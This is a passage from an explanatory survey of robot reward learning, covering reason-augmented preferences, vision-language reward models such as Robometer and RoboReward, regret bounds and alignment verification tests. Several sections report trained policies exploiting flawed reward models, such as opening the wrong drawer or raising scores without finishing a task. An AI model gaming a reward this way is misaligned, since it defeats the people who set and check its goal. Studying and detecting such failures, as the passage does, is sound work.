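When the owner picks one path over another, she could also say why. If she said "because it stayed away from the laptop", the robot would learn something it could not learn from any number of choices on one table without reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReCouPLe, a method that learns from such reasons.

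ReCouPLe turns each trajectory into a list of numbers φ, and a fixed language model turns the reason into another list ψ of the same length. The method then finds the part of φ that points in the same direction as ψ:

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

Training makes this part explain the person's choice. The stricter of two versions also trains the rest of φ to give both trajectories the same reward, so that nothing unrelated to the reason can explain the choice.

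In a simulated test of this, a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in a second task, placing a cube in a bin. A program generated 1,000 preferences per task, each with the reason that "the cube is larger". With the colours swapped, a model trained only on picking, without reasons, ranked 54% of the picking pairs correctly, hardly better than guessing. Training on both tasks raised this to 60%, and adding reasons raised it to 82%. The second task probably matters to this result, since the same reason has to explain choosing a red cube in one task and a blue cube in the other.

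Reasons also made additional data more useful. Doubling the number of preferences halved the errors when reasons were included, raising accuracy from 82% to 91%. Without reasons, it removed less than a quarter of the errors, raising accuracy from 60% to 69%. When only a quarter of the preferences came with a reason, accuracy was still 78%. With camera images as input, the strict version of ReCouPLe got 71% of the picking pairs right after the colours changed. The models trained without reasons got only 17% right, because they relied mostly on colour. Policies trained on the strict version's rewards also succeeded more often.

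Reasons did not always help. With four tasks, the strict version scored 86% at pulling a cube, against 91% for a model trained on the same tasks without reasons. The looser version, which lets the rest of φ differ between trajectories, reached only 63% in the picking task. It did better than the strict version in another simulated test, where the preferred trajectories differed in many ways and the reasons varied.

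Hwang and colleagues used no human feedback or physical robot, and their generated reason for the cubes was always correct. A person might give a reason that is true but too vague to help. Someone watching the feeding robot might say, "because the spoon got closer to the mouth", which fits the right rule and the one that sends the spoon behind the head equally well.

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected reasons as well as preferences in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Annotators answered 350 questions about pairs of trajectories from a simulated off-road vehicle and ticked reasons for their choices, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the reasons. The researchers then added its output, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, to a hand-written reward and trained a policy on the total.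 Three people who didn't know which policy was which compared the resulting trajectories.

They also tried adding a penalty for learned rewards that are very large or change abruptly from one step to the next. This is simpler and requires no reasons.

| What the reward model learned from | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Preferred by raters, weight 0.1 | Preferred by raters, weight 0.2 |
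|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with the penalty | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with the penalty | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Training on reasons as well as choices worked better than training on choices alone, especially in the raters' judgement, but the penalty without reasons did at least as well. Combining reasons with the penalty kept the vehicle furthest from obstacles, but at the higher weight it reached the goal less often than with the penalty alone. Reasons may therefore help partly by discouraging the network from learning extreme rewards, which the penalty can also do without anyone having to give reasons. Unlike ReCouPLe, this model only has to predict the reasons, and its reward doesn't have to depend on them. Nayak and colleagues also didn't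 build a misleading correlation into the training data and then reverse it, so their results can't show whether reasons from real people would have stopped the robot from picking up the red cube.

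## How reliable are reward models built on pretrained vision and language models?

Nayak and colleagues used 350 answers from annotators to teach one simulated vehicle one task. Collecting new answers for every task a household robot has to do, such as opening drawers, folding towels and carrying coffee, would take far too long. Several groups have therefore built general-purpose reward models, which score a video of a robot by how well the robot carries out a written instruction. The groups start with a vision-language model pretrained on vast amounts of images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots.

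The coffee owner's weights describe what she cares about, whereas a general-purpose reward model learns from strangers' recordings and estimates how much of an instruction the robot has carried out. The instruction "Bring me the coffee" doesn't mention the laptop, so the model's score may not reflect what she wants the robot to do around it.

### How Robometer learns to score a video

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model of this kind on just over a million recordings, which cover 21 types of robot and include some videos of people working in kitchens.

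Successful recordings are easy to label. If a demonstration has T frames, its progress at frame t is t/T, so the middle frame gets 0.5 and the last gets 1. This doesn't work for failures. A robot that drops a marker just before reaching the pen holder has made no obvious percentage of progress. Robometer therefore also learns from comparisons between two videos, which come from three sources:

- Two attempts at the same instruction, where one succeeded or got further. The better attempt should win.
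- Two videos of different tasks, with the instruction for one of them. The video that matches the instruction should win, and the other gets a progress of 0.
- One successful video and a copy that runs partly backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work. The original should win.

The researchers don't have to ask people which video is better, because the answer follows from the recordings' existing labels or from how the researchers built the pair. The network receives both videos together and outputs the probability that the first is better. When Liang and colleagues instead had the model score each video separately and compared the scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, it was much worse at ranking attempts. After training, Robometer can also estimate progress and the probability of success at each of eight frames from a single video.

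### Tests on recorded video

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained the closest competitor, RoboReward, on about 45,000 examples. It scores each whole attempt from 1 to 5. Most of the available recordings show successes, so the researchers created failures by keeping the video and changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial failure if the instruction is changed to putting the pepper on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short. Without these artificial failures, the average error of the smaller of their two models rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

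Liang and colleagues compared the models on videos of physical robots and human hands from three institutions, none of which were in any model's training data. They measured how closely each model's score rose with time during successful attempts. They also calculated Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the model puts every failed, partly successful and successful attempt at a task in the right order, and 0 if it gets as many pairs wrong as right.

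| Model | Correlation with time in successful videos | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Robometer, no failed recordings | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Robometer, no failed recordings or comparisons | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The correlation between scores and time is nearly the same for all versions of Robometer, even though one of them is poor at ranking failures below successes. A model can achieve a high correlation on successful videos by giving later frames higher scores, but this tells us little about how it will score a video in which the robot drops something. A robot that is still learning fails most of the time, so the ranking matters more than the correlation.

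When Robometer compared pairs of videos directly, it chose the better attempt at the same task 82.5% of the time and the video that matched the instruction 97.6% of the time. Judging how well a robot did something seems to be harder for it than judging what the robot was doing.

### Training physical robots

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026, *Physical AI*). Liang and colleagues used Robometer to improve an existing VLA policy, π0, on a physical Franka arm. They left π0 unchanged and trained a second network to choose the random noise from which π0 generates its movements. Robometer's output served as the reward and determined when an attempt counted as a success, so a person only had to put the objects back.

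In one task, the arm had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on the table. Robometer raised its success rate from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, while the rate reached 55% with the smaller RoboReward model. In a two-step task, putting corn in a pot and then putting on the lid, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70% and RoboReward left it at 20%. RoboReward often gave its top score when the arm had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and rewarded the mistake. Each success rate comes from only 20 attempts, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance.

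Lee and colleagues compared human feedback with two reward models by training a physical WidowX arm on two tasks. The reward came either from one of the models or from a person who marked each attempt as a success or failure. The arm started with a diffusion policy, which had learned from demonstrations to turn random noise into movements.

| Source of the reward | Success at moving a toy monkey | Success at opening a drawer |
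|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The person was still the best judge, but RoboReward produced much of the same improvement without anyone labelling an attempt. This is the strongest argument for these models, because training can take thousands of attempts and few owners would sit through them all. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robot data, did much worse than RoboReward here and also had a larger average error on recorded video (0.91 points against 0.67).

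Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulator. Across three tasks and reward models of varying quality, the reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts had a correlation of 0.83 with the policy's performance after training. They conclude that testing a reward model on recorded video is a good guide to how useful it will be.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Robometer was the reward model in the experiment described earlier, where training made a physical arm open the wrong drawer more often. Luo and colleagues also trained policies on the simulator's own record of whether the right drawer had opened. On the physical arm, those policies succeeded in 20.0% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 10.0%. Policies trained on Robometer's scores opened the wrong drawer in 24.2%. The fault was therefore in the scores, not the training method. RoboReward's larger model caused the same problem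 in the simulator.

Robometer had looked accurate beforehand. If we pick one success and one failure at random from the policy's first attempts in the simulator, Robometer scores the success higher 85% of the time. This drops to 54%, close to chance, if the failure is one where the arm opened the wrong drawer. The overall figure is high because in most failures the arm achieved almost nothing, and those failures are easy to recognise.

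Training then increased both kinds of attempt that got high scores. Suppose a policy maximises its score minus a penalty for moving away from the policy it started with. The best such policy changes the frequency of each possible attempt in proportion to

exp(r / λ)

where r is the attempt's score and λ is the strength of the penalty. The table applies this to Luo and colleagues' simulated drawer, with two simplifications: every attempt gets the average score for its outcome, and λ is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration.

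| Outcome | Average score | Share before training | Share the formula predicts | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 0.64 | 17% | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14% | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 69% | 47% | 48% |

With a strong penalty, opening the wrong drawer can become more common even if it scores lower than opening the right one, as long as it scores above the average attempt. As the penalty weakens, the highest-scoring attempts come to dominate. In some of Luo and colleagues' simulated runs, most of those attempts opened the wrong drawer, and the success rate fell.

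This is consistent with the correlation that Lee and colleagues found, because they measured success, and success rose in most of the drawer experiments too. A more accurate reward model may well produce a robot that succeeds more often but has worse failures. Fluri and colleagues' proof allows for this, since low average error can coexist with high regret, and this happened in the drawer experiments with a widely trained model and a physical arm.

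False successes do more harm if the model decides when the robot has finished. Liang and colleagues recommend a method that ends an attempt when Robometer's predicted probability of success passes 0.6. In a set of simulated drawer attempts, the prediction passed 0.6 in 89% of those that opened the wrong drawer and 73% of those that opened the right one.

In another simulated task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while a similar cube stood nearby. Robometer gave higher scores when the stacked cube came from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube it was. When the wrong cube started there, training raised the rate at which the robot stacked it from 20% to 69%. With the cubes swapped, training lowered that rate from 18% to zero. A researcher who tested only the second arrangement would have concluded that Robometer could tell the cubes apart.

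Luo and colleagues found a fix for policies that train in a simulator. After each attempt, they return every object the instruction doesn't mention to its starting position, render the video again and have Robometer score the new version. The new video shows the wrong drawer back in its starting position, so the average score for opening it in the simulator fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the average of 0.27 for all attempts. On the physical arm, policies trained this way opened the right drawer in 18.3% of trials and the wrong one in 10.8%. The fix works only for mistakes that move something. If a robot carries coffee over a laptop, the laptop stays where it was, so the new video would look the same as the old one.

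The results can be even worse with a general vision-language model not trained as a reward model. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained on a nut-assembly task using such a model's scores. The scores rose throughout training, but the policy never completed the task by the environment's own measure.

### Wording, cameras and touch

A reward model should give the same video the same score however a person words the instruction. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* with 2,390 recordings of physical robots and 21,673 rewritten instructions. One model gave a video a 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and a 5 for a rewording with the same meaning. Among general vision-language models, between 5% and 61% of videos got both a failing and a passing score, depending on the model and the kind of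 rewording. For the two RoboReward models, which were trained on scored robot videos, the range was 3% to 11%. Larger general models weren't reliably more consistent, so this training seems to help more than size does.

Jeung and colleagues also used models to choose the best of several recorded attempts. Among models with similar average error, those with less contradictory scores chose better attempts. The researchers didn't train a robot on the scores, so it's unclear how much harm the contradictions do during training. Training a robot with only one wording avoids the contradictions, but the rewards may be consistently wrong.

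Accuracy also varies with the robot and the scene. RoboReward's larger model had an average error of 0.67 points across Lee and colleagues' benchmark, but 1.39 on recordings of one two-armed robot. GPT-5's average error ranged from 0.28 to 1.37. The robot, room and camera position all differ between these recordings, so we can't tell how much the camera view matters by itself. Still, a good overall score is weak evidence that a model will be accurate in a particular kitchen.

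Some failures are hard to detect with any camera. Gao and colleagues point out that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass, its friction and its contact with the gripper uncertain. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer may miss a poor grasp until something visibly slips. They tested it on 100 attempts by a physical robot arm, 70 of which had failed. Its average F1 score, a measure of detection on which 1 is perfect, was 0.81. The score was 0.94 for moving a banana but only 0.58 for folding a towel. F1 combines missed failures and false alarms in one number, so an owner can't use it to work out how often the robot would carry on after something had gone wrong.

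### Finishing the task or doing it her way

A reward model that judged success perfectly would still not have learned the coffee owner's values. If the cup arrives safely, the path straight over the laptop and the slow detour are both successful recordings of "Bring me the coffee". Robometer's training gives both a final progress of 1. It compares attempts at the same instruction only when one did better, so nothing in the training favours the detour. The person who marked attempts for Lee and colleagues also recorded only whether the arm had succeeded.

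The owner could put her preference in the instruction: "Bring me the coffee and keep it away from the laptop." Adding detail sometimes helps. When Liang and colleagues described each step of making coffee, Robometer's progress score rose steadily through the video, but with a brief instruction it stalled. However, the score doesn't always reflect the details. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Its scores might also fail to reflect which object the owner wants the cup kept away from.

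*In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method intended to learn how a particular person wants a job done, called *in-context learning from human feedback* (ICLHF). The value model is a list of sentences describing the person's preferences. The person can state a preference or rearrange what the robot has put down, and a language model writes out the preference this suggests. The sentences go into the prompt for the next plan, along with reports of physical problems such as collisions. No network needs retraining, so a single correction can affect the next task. When the list gets too long for the prompt, the language model condenses it into more general preferences.

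To test this, the researchers assembled a benchmark of 15 household activities in 22 scenes, including tidying, cleaning, packing and loading. They supplied a preference for each type of activity, such as laying things flat on the table instead of stacking them. In one set of simulated tests, the robot had to infer a preference from how five to ten objects were rearranged, then apply it to a new scene. The baseline was the same language model without the preference-learning part of the prompt.

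| | Blocks, with ICLHF's prompt | Blocks, without | Everyday objects, with ICLHF's prompt | Everyday objects, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the written preference to the true one (maximum 1) | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Score for applying the preference | 85.5 | 66.7 | 93.3 | 89.0 |
| Score for feasibility of the plan | 13.0 | 8.4 | 26.5 | 10.7 |

ICLHF's prompt made a large difference to how well the language model described the preference, but the similarity measure used to judge this is crude. It compares the general meaning of two sentences, so it can rate "stack the boxes" as close to "don't stack the boxes". With everyday objects, the prompt hardly changed how well the robot applied the preference. This may be because the language model already knew how people usually arrange such things, which Li and colleagues noticed in other tests. If so, the prompt would be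 most useful for people with unusual habits.

The feasibility scores, apparently out of 100, were low even with the full prompt. The planner was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model from 2023, so a current model would probably do better. Li and colleagues also ran the method on a physical Franka arm, which tidied a table according to a stated preference and then applied that preference to a new scene. They show pictures of the results but report no success rates, and they didn't test whether the robot could learn preferences people brought from their own homes.

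An owner can read and correct a sentence much more easily than a neural network's parameters. But a sentence usually leaves out how much a preference matters. With the owner's weights from the original table, avoiding the laptop is worth a level detour of up to 17 extra steps. The instruction "Keep the coffee away from the laptop" doesn't include that limit, so the robot would take the detour whether it added 17 steps or 70, unless the language model guessed the longest detour she would accept.

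## How can a value model be checked before it is used?

Suppose the coffee robot's owner has given it a few demonstrations and wants to know whether it is ready to carry a full cup. Letting it try could ruin her laptop. She can't compare its weights with her own because she has never written hers down, and a robot that predicts most of her choices correctly might still spill the coffee. Instead, the robot can use its own uncertainty to estimate how badly it might perform, or someone can test it independently.

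### How a robot can estimate its own regret

To calculate its regret, the robot would need the owner's true reward function. But a robot that uses Bayesian IRL has a posterior, so it can calculate what its regret would be if any particular reward function were the true one. Trinh and colleagues use this to let a robot decide when it has seen enough demonstrations. After each one, the robot plans the best policy for the most probable reward function, then draws a sample of reward functions from the posterior. For each sampled function R, it calculates the *normalised regret* of its policy:

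(V_best(R) − V_robot(R)) / (V_best(R) − V_random(R))

The three values are the total rewards under R for the best possible policy, the robot's policy and a policy that picks actions at random. A result of 0 means the robot's policy is the best possible, and 1 means it is no better than acting at random. The division removes the units, so doubling every reward doesn't change the result.

The robot then sorts the results and picks a high one, such as the value that 95% of them don't exceed. Financial analysts call this figure the *value-at-risk*. If it is below a threshold the user has chosen, the robot stops asking for demonstrations.

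In the earlier example with two hypotheses, one detour raised the probability that the owner wants to protect the laptop to 0.89, so the robot plans to take the detour. If she wants to protect the laptop, the robot's regret is zero. If she is indifferent, the detour is worth −3, the straight path −1 and a random choice between them −2, so the normalised regret is 2. Out of 100 samples, about 11 give a regret of 2 and the rest give 0. When the samples are sorted from lowest to highest, the 95th value is almost certainly 2, so the robot asks for another demonstration. A second detour raises the probability that she wants to protect the laptop to 0.985, so only one or two samples in 100 give a regret of 2, and the 95th value drops to 0.

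However, 100 samples give only a rough idea of where the true 95% quantile lies. Each sample has a 95% chance of falling below it, so the chance that the jth sorted value lies above it is the chance that fewer than j of the n samples fall below it:

P(true quantile < jth value) = Σ C(n, i) · 0.95^i · 0.05^(n−i), summed from i = 0 to j − 1

With 100 samples sorted from lowest to highest, the chance of not underestimating the true 95% quantile is 38% using the 95th value, 88% using the 98th and 96% using the 99th. A robot that wants to be 95% sure of not underestimating the quantile must therefore use the 99th value. That value is still 2 about 46% of the time after two detours, but only about 2% of the time after three. Drawing more samples reduces the extra margin needed, but not the robot's uncertainty about the owner.

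### Stopping at the right time

Trinh and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones in four simulated environments, using generated demonstrations. One simpler rule stops when the policy has stayed the same for several demonstrations in a row. The other holds back some demonstrations and stops when the policy reproduces all of them.

In the two environments with a finite list of states, the regret bound almost always stopped at the right time, with F1 scores near 1 for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. It needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the rule that held some demonstrations back. Waiting for an unchanged policy took slightly fewer demonstrations than the bound but was much less accurate, because a policy also stops changing when successive demonstrations all show the same thing. In the two environments with continuous states, both simpler rules needed far more demonstrations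 than the bound. Across all four environments, the bound's F1 scores were not significantly better than those of the rule that held demonstrations back, so its main advantage over that rule was needing fewer demonstrations.

Eleven people then taught a simulated agent through an online interface, without knowing which rule was in use. Each gave one action at a time in a grid world and a driving task. They received a reward function for the grid world and wrote their own for the driving task. The regret threshold was 0.3.

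| | Regret bound | Unchanged policy | Held-back demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of states demonstrated, grid | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Share of states demonstrated, driving | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Rating of the final policy out of 5, grid | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Rating of the final policy out of 5, driving | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. People needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated teachers, perhaps because people chose informative ones, while the simulated teachers chose states at random. The participants also made mistakes. Even in the driving task, where they had written the reward function themselves, 8% of their demonstrations were not the best action according to that function.

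A robot can learn from even fewer demonstrations if it chooses which states they cover. When Trinh and colleagues had the robot request a demonstration at the state with the highest bound on regret, it needed about 13% fewer states in the two simpler simulated environments. They also describe a version for robots that already have a safe but mediocre policy, which stops requesting demonstrations when the new policy is very likely to beat the old one by a chosen percentage. None of these tests used a physical robot.

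### Why the bound is so much tighter than older guarantees

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) introduced the method. Earlier guarantees, including one from Abbeel and Ng's work, require far more data because they hold for every possible reward function, even those the demonstrations make very unlikely. Trinh and colleagues calculated that, in one set of grid worlds, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee would need 1,624,056 demonstrations to limit normalised regret to 0.1 with 95% confidence. A Bayesian bound can be tighter because it gives little weight to reward functions that the evidence makes improbable.

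Brown and Niekum illustrated the difference with a simulated highway. They gave the system one 100-step demonstration of safe driving, in which the car changed lanes at random. The system then had to rank three policies from best to worst.

| Policy | Average collisions | Worst-case bound on regret | Value-at-risk bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
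| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound finds the feature whose total differs most from the demonstrator's and assumes that the demonstrator cares only about that feature. The safe driver spent far more time in the right lane than the demonstrator, so this bound ranked it last, behind the driver that tried to hit cars. The value-at-risk bound ranked all three drivers correctly because it used Bayesian IRL, which looks at the demonstrator's individual actions and can infer that someone who steers around cars probably doesn't want to hit them.

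### When the robot is sure and wrong

The bound is reliable only if the posterior used to calculate it is accurate enough. Brown and Niekum tested this with generated demonstrations in which one action in five was random. The bound was still reliable when the rationality coefficient was between about 1 and 10. With a coefficient of 50, the robot treated the random actions as deliberate, and its bound was often lower than its actual regret. Trinh and colleagues found that when up to about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, a robot using their rule wrongly decided that it had seen enough in less than 5% of cases. They suggest estimating how reliable a person is before the teaching begins.

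A missing feature is harder to deal with. After five wide paths, the robot with no feature for the owner's clothes was 99% sure that she didn't care about the laptop. It would plan to go straight across, and its regret would be zero under 99% of its posterior. The 95% quantile would therefore also be zero, so the robot would report that it had learned enough and then carry the cup over the laptop. A robot that also learns β, as Bobu and colleagues propose, would keep asking. Its belief stayed at about 50%, so about half of its samples would give a high regret whichever path it chose.

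The bound works much better when the ambiguity is between hypotheses the robot does have. On the original table, "avoid the laptop" and "keep left" lead to the same path, so the difference between them correctly has no effect on the bound. When the owner moves the laptop, the robot can repeat the calculation for the new layout before it moves. If it still assigns the two hypotheses equal probability, half of its samples give a normalised regret of 2, which shows that it should ask for a demonstration there.

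### A driving test for values

A tester can tell whether the robot will take the slow detour without knowing all of its weights. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) use this to design what they call a "driver's test", a short set of questions that any robot can take. They count a robot as aligned if its regret under the person's reward function is at most ε in every state, and as exactly aligned if ε is zero.

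In the coffee example, the robot's weights w′ lead to the slow detour if they satisfy two inequalities:

w′ · (Φ(slow) − Φ(straight)) > 0

w′ · (Φ(slow) − Φ(fast)) > 0

The slow detour takes four more steps than the straight path but spends three fewer steps above the laptop. If the robot's weight on time is −1, the first inequality holds whenever its laptop weight is below −1.33, and the second holds whenever its tilt weight is below −2. The robot with a laptop weight of −1 fails, and the one with −2 passes. A tester who can't see the weights can ask the robot which path it prefers in each pair.

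In a larger task, there is one inequality for each combination of a state, a best action and a worse action. Most are redundant, and a standard calculation removes them. The inequalities have to be strict because otherwise a robot whose weights are all zero would satisfy them, and that robot might do anything.

How much a pass proves depends on what the tester can ask for:

| What the tester can obtain from the robot | Questions needed | What a pass proves |
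|---|---|---|
| Its reward weights | One | Exact alignment |
| Its reward in chosen states | At most one per feature | Exact alignment |
| Its estimates of future reward | At most (d + 1) per feature, where d is the largest number of states an action can lead to | Exact alignment |
| Its preferences between paths | Depends on the task | Exact alignment |
| The actions it would take in chosen states | Depends on the method | Nothing for certain |

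The guarantees assume that the tester knows the true reward function, that this function and the robot's are weighted sums of the same features, and that the robot always plans perfectly by its own reward. In a simulated grid with a goal, plain ground and water, two preference questions were enough for the test: whether the robot preferred reaching the goal to walking around, and whether it preferred walking on the ground to walking in the water.

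Exact verification is impossible when the tester sees only the robot's actions, because a robot that answers correctly once might act differently the next time. Brown and colleagues instead tested three rules of thumb for choosing which states to ask about, using simulated grid worlds. The first picks *critical states*, where the best action is much better than the average one, an idea from earlier work on helping people decide when to trust a robot. It asked many redundant questions, since the same thing is often at stake in several states. The second chooses whole paths that would teach the reward function most efficiently. It was nearly always accurate and took fewer questions. The third asks only about the states behind the non-redundant inequalities. It took even fewer questions but passed more misaligned robots.

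### Testing a robot when nobody can write down the reward

The coffee owner can't supply a list of weights, so a program has to build the test from her choices. It asks her to compare pairs of paths, estimates her weights from the answers and keeps the pairs that matter. To allow for a small regret ε, it drops pairs whose estimated rewards differ by less than ε. The robot passes if its choices on the remaining pairs match hers.

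Brown and colleagues tried this in a driving simulator. When a program generated the answers from a known reward function, the best tests correctly classified every reward function they were given, and one of them needed only six of the original 100 questions. Collecting more than 50 answers added little. In a small pilot with answers from real people, the test was 72% accurate. That is much too low for deciding whether a robot may carry coffee over electronics, though the pilot was only a first attempt. If the owner's answers are inconsistent, or depend on things that the features leave out, the test will have the same errors.

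A pass also applies only to the environment the test was built for. If clutter adds ten steps to each detour, the laptop weight has to be below −4.67, so the robot with a weight of −2, which passed on the clear table, would fail. When the tester knows which layouts the robot will face, they can combine the inequalities from all of them.

The same paper proves that two tests are enough to verify alignment in every environment with the same states and the same true reward function, however actions work there. By comparison, Amin and Singh's method for learning the reward function needs a number of environments that grows with the logarithm of the number of states, so checking can take fewer environments than learning. But the tester must be able to build any environment, including ones with different physics, and see the robot's complete policy in each, which is possible in some simulators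 but not in a real kitchen.

Short tests also depend on the reward having few features. The robot whose model overrated the path that tips coffee into the keyboard had 1,000 paths to choose from. If its model can rate each path independently of the others, a test must compare the best path with each of the other 999 to prove that the robot will choose it. Brown and colleagues point out that the features can come from a neural network, as long as the reward is a weighted sum of them. That makes the mathematics apply to more robots, but the person's reward function must then also be a weighted sum of the network's features, which is difficult to check.

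### Measuring how wrong a reward function is

A pass-or-fail test does little to help an engineer choose the better of two imperfect reward functions. Training a policy on each and comparing the results is slow, and the results depend partly on the training method. Several researchers have therefore proposed ways to compare reward functions directly.

EPIC, which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021, first adjusts both reward functions in a standard way that cancels any potential-based bonuses. It then calculates the correlation ρ between them over a chosen set of moves, and converts it to a distance:

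distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 if the two functions differ only in scale and harmless bonuses, and 1 if they are exact opposites. *STARC* (2023) defines a family of distances that also standardise the bonuses and the scale, but are more firmly linked to regret. A small STARC distance limits how much true reward the robot can lose from any policy change that raises the learned reward, while a large one means that some such change loses a lot of true reward.

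Both need the true reward function for comparison. Researchers have one in a simulator, where these distances are useful for testing learning methods, but the coffee owner doesn't. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, replace the true reward with a person's rankings. Their *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* counts the pairs of trajectories that the person and the reward function rank the same way (P) and the opposite way (Q):

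coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

X is the number of pairs that only the reward function ranks as equal, and Y is the number that only the person ranks as equal. The coefficient is 1 if the two agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Rescaling the reward doesn't change it. In tasks that run indefinitely, potential-based bonuses don't change it either, if the trajectories in each pair start from the same states.

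The table below applies both measures to the coffee example. EPIC compares individual moves, but the distance here uses its formula on the totals of the three paths to keep the arithmetic short.

| Learned weights (time, tilt, laptop) | Totals (straight, slow, fast) | Distance from the owner's reward | Alignment coefficient | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −8, −12 | −60, −32, −38 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
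| −1, −4, −2 | −18, −16, −19 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0 |
| −1, −1, −6 | −28.5, −14.5, −13 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 3 |
| −1, −4, −1 | −15, −16, −19 | 0.88 | −0.33 | 14 |

The second and third robots have the same coefficient, and the third has a much smaller distance, but only the third has any regret. The third robot's error is small but changes which path ranks first, so the robot takes the fast detour and tilts the cup. The second robot ranks the straight path above the fast detour, which would leave the owner 11 worse off if something blocked the slow detour. Because the distance includes mistakes that matter only in other circumstances, it is a better guide to how robust a reward function is than to what the robot will do today.

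### Ranking gambles as well as outcomes

Muslimani and colleagues give an example in which a self-driving car's reward function is 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. This ranks the three outcomes as most people would. But a policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an average reward of 4, which ranks it above staying parked, while a person would probably rather stay parked. These four options form six pairs, and the person and the reward function agree on five of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If the person had ranked only the three certain outcomes, the coefficient would have been 1. Staying parked would rank above this policy only if the reward for a crash were below −90.

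The result depends on which trajectories the person ranks. Tien and colleagues' feeding model ranked 97.6% of test pairs correctly, which corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.95, but the robot trained on it still moved the spoon behind the person's head. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking different kinds of trajectories, such as those from agents partly trained on different reward functions. In their small grid world, 12 trajectories chosen this way gave nearly the same results as 1,200. A policy trained on the feeding model would have been a good source of such trajectories, because comparing it once with a successful policy would have revealed the fault.

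The coefficient seems to help engineers. Eleven people with experience of reinforcement learning chose between pairs of reward functions for an agent that has to find food and water in the grid world. They picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. Average workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's own measure of success, so it had none of the errors a real expert would make. The comparison also leaves out the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

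Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used a person's judgements and a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of video clips of a simulated Lunar Lander. Eleven other practitioners then adjusted eight reward weights to match 15 of these choices. All of them could see the total reward of each clip, and six could also see the trajectory alignment coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was just significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were so small that the true difference could be much larger or smaller. Even with the coefficient, people changed the weights 44 times on average.

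The same paper therefore describes a method that trains a reward model to maximise a smoothed version of the coefficient directly. Each pair contributes between −1 and 1 to the score, so a single mislabelled pair can't dominate. Under the usual Bradley-Terry training, the penalty for a confident disagreement has no upper limit. In three simulated tasks, the new method did as well as the usual one or better. But once a reward model has been trained to maximise the coefficient on one set of comparisons, a high score on that set is no longer independent evidence. Checking the model requires new comparisons, preferably of behaviour that the training set didn't include.

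### Checks that don't need a model of the person

*Conformal prediction* uses a record of past results instead of assumptions about how people choose. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses it to decide when a robot that might spill a bottle should switch to a backup controller. The method starts with n examples that have known outcomes, each with a score, and a tolerated error rate α. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. A new example's score then falls at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α.

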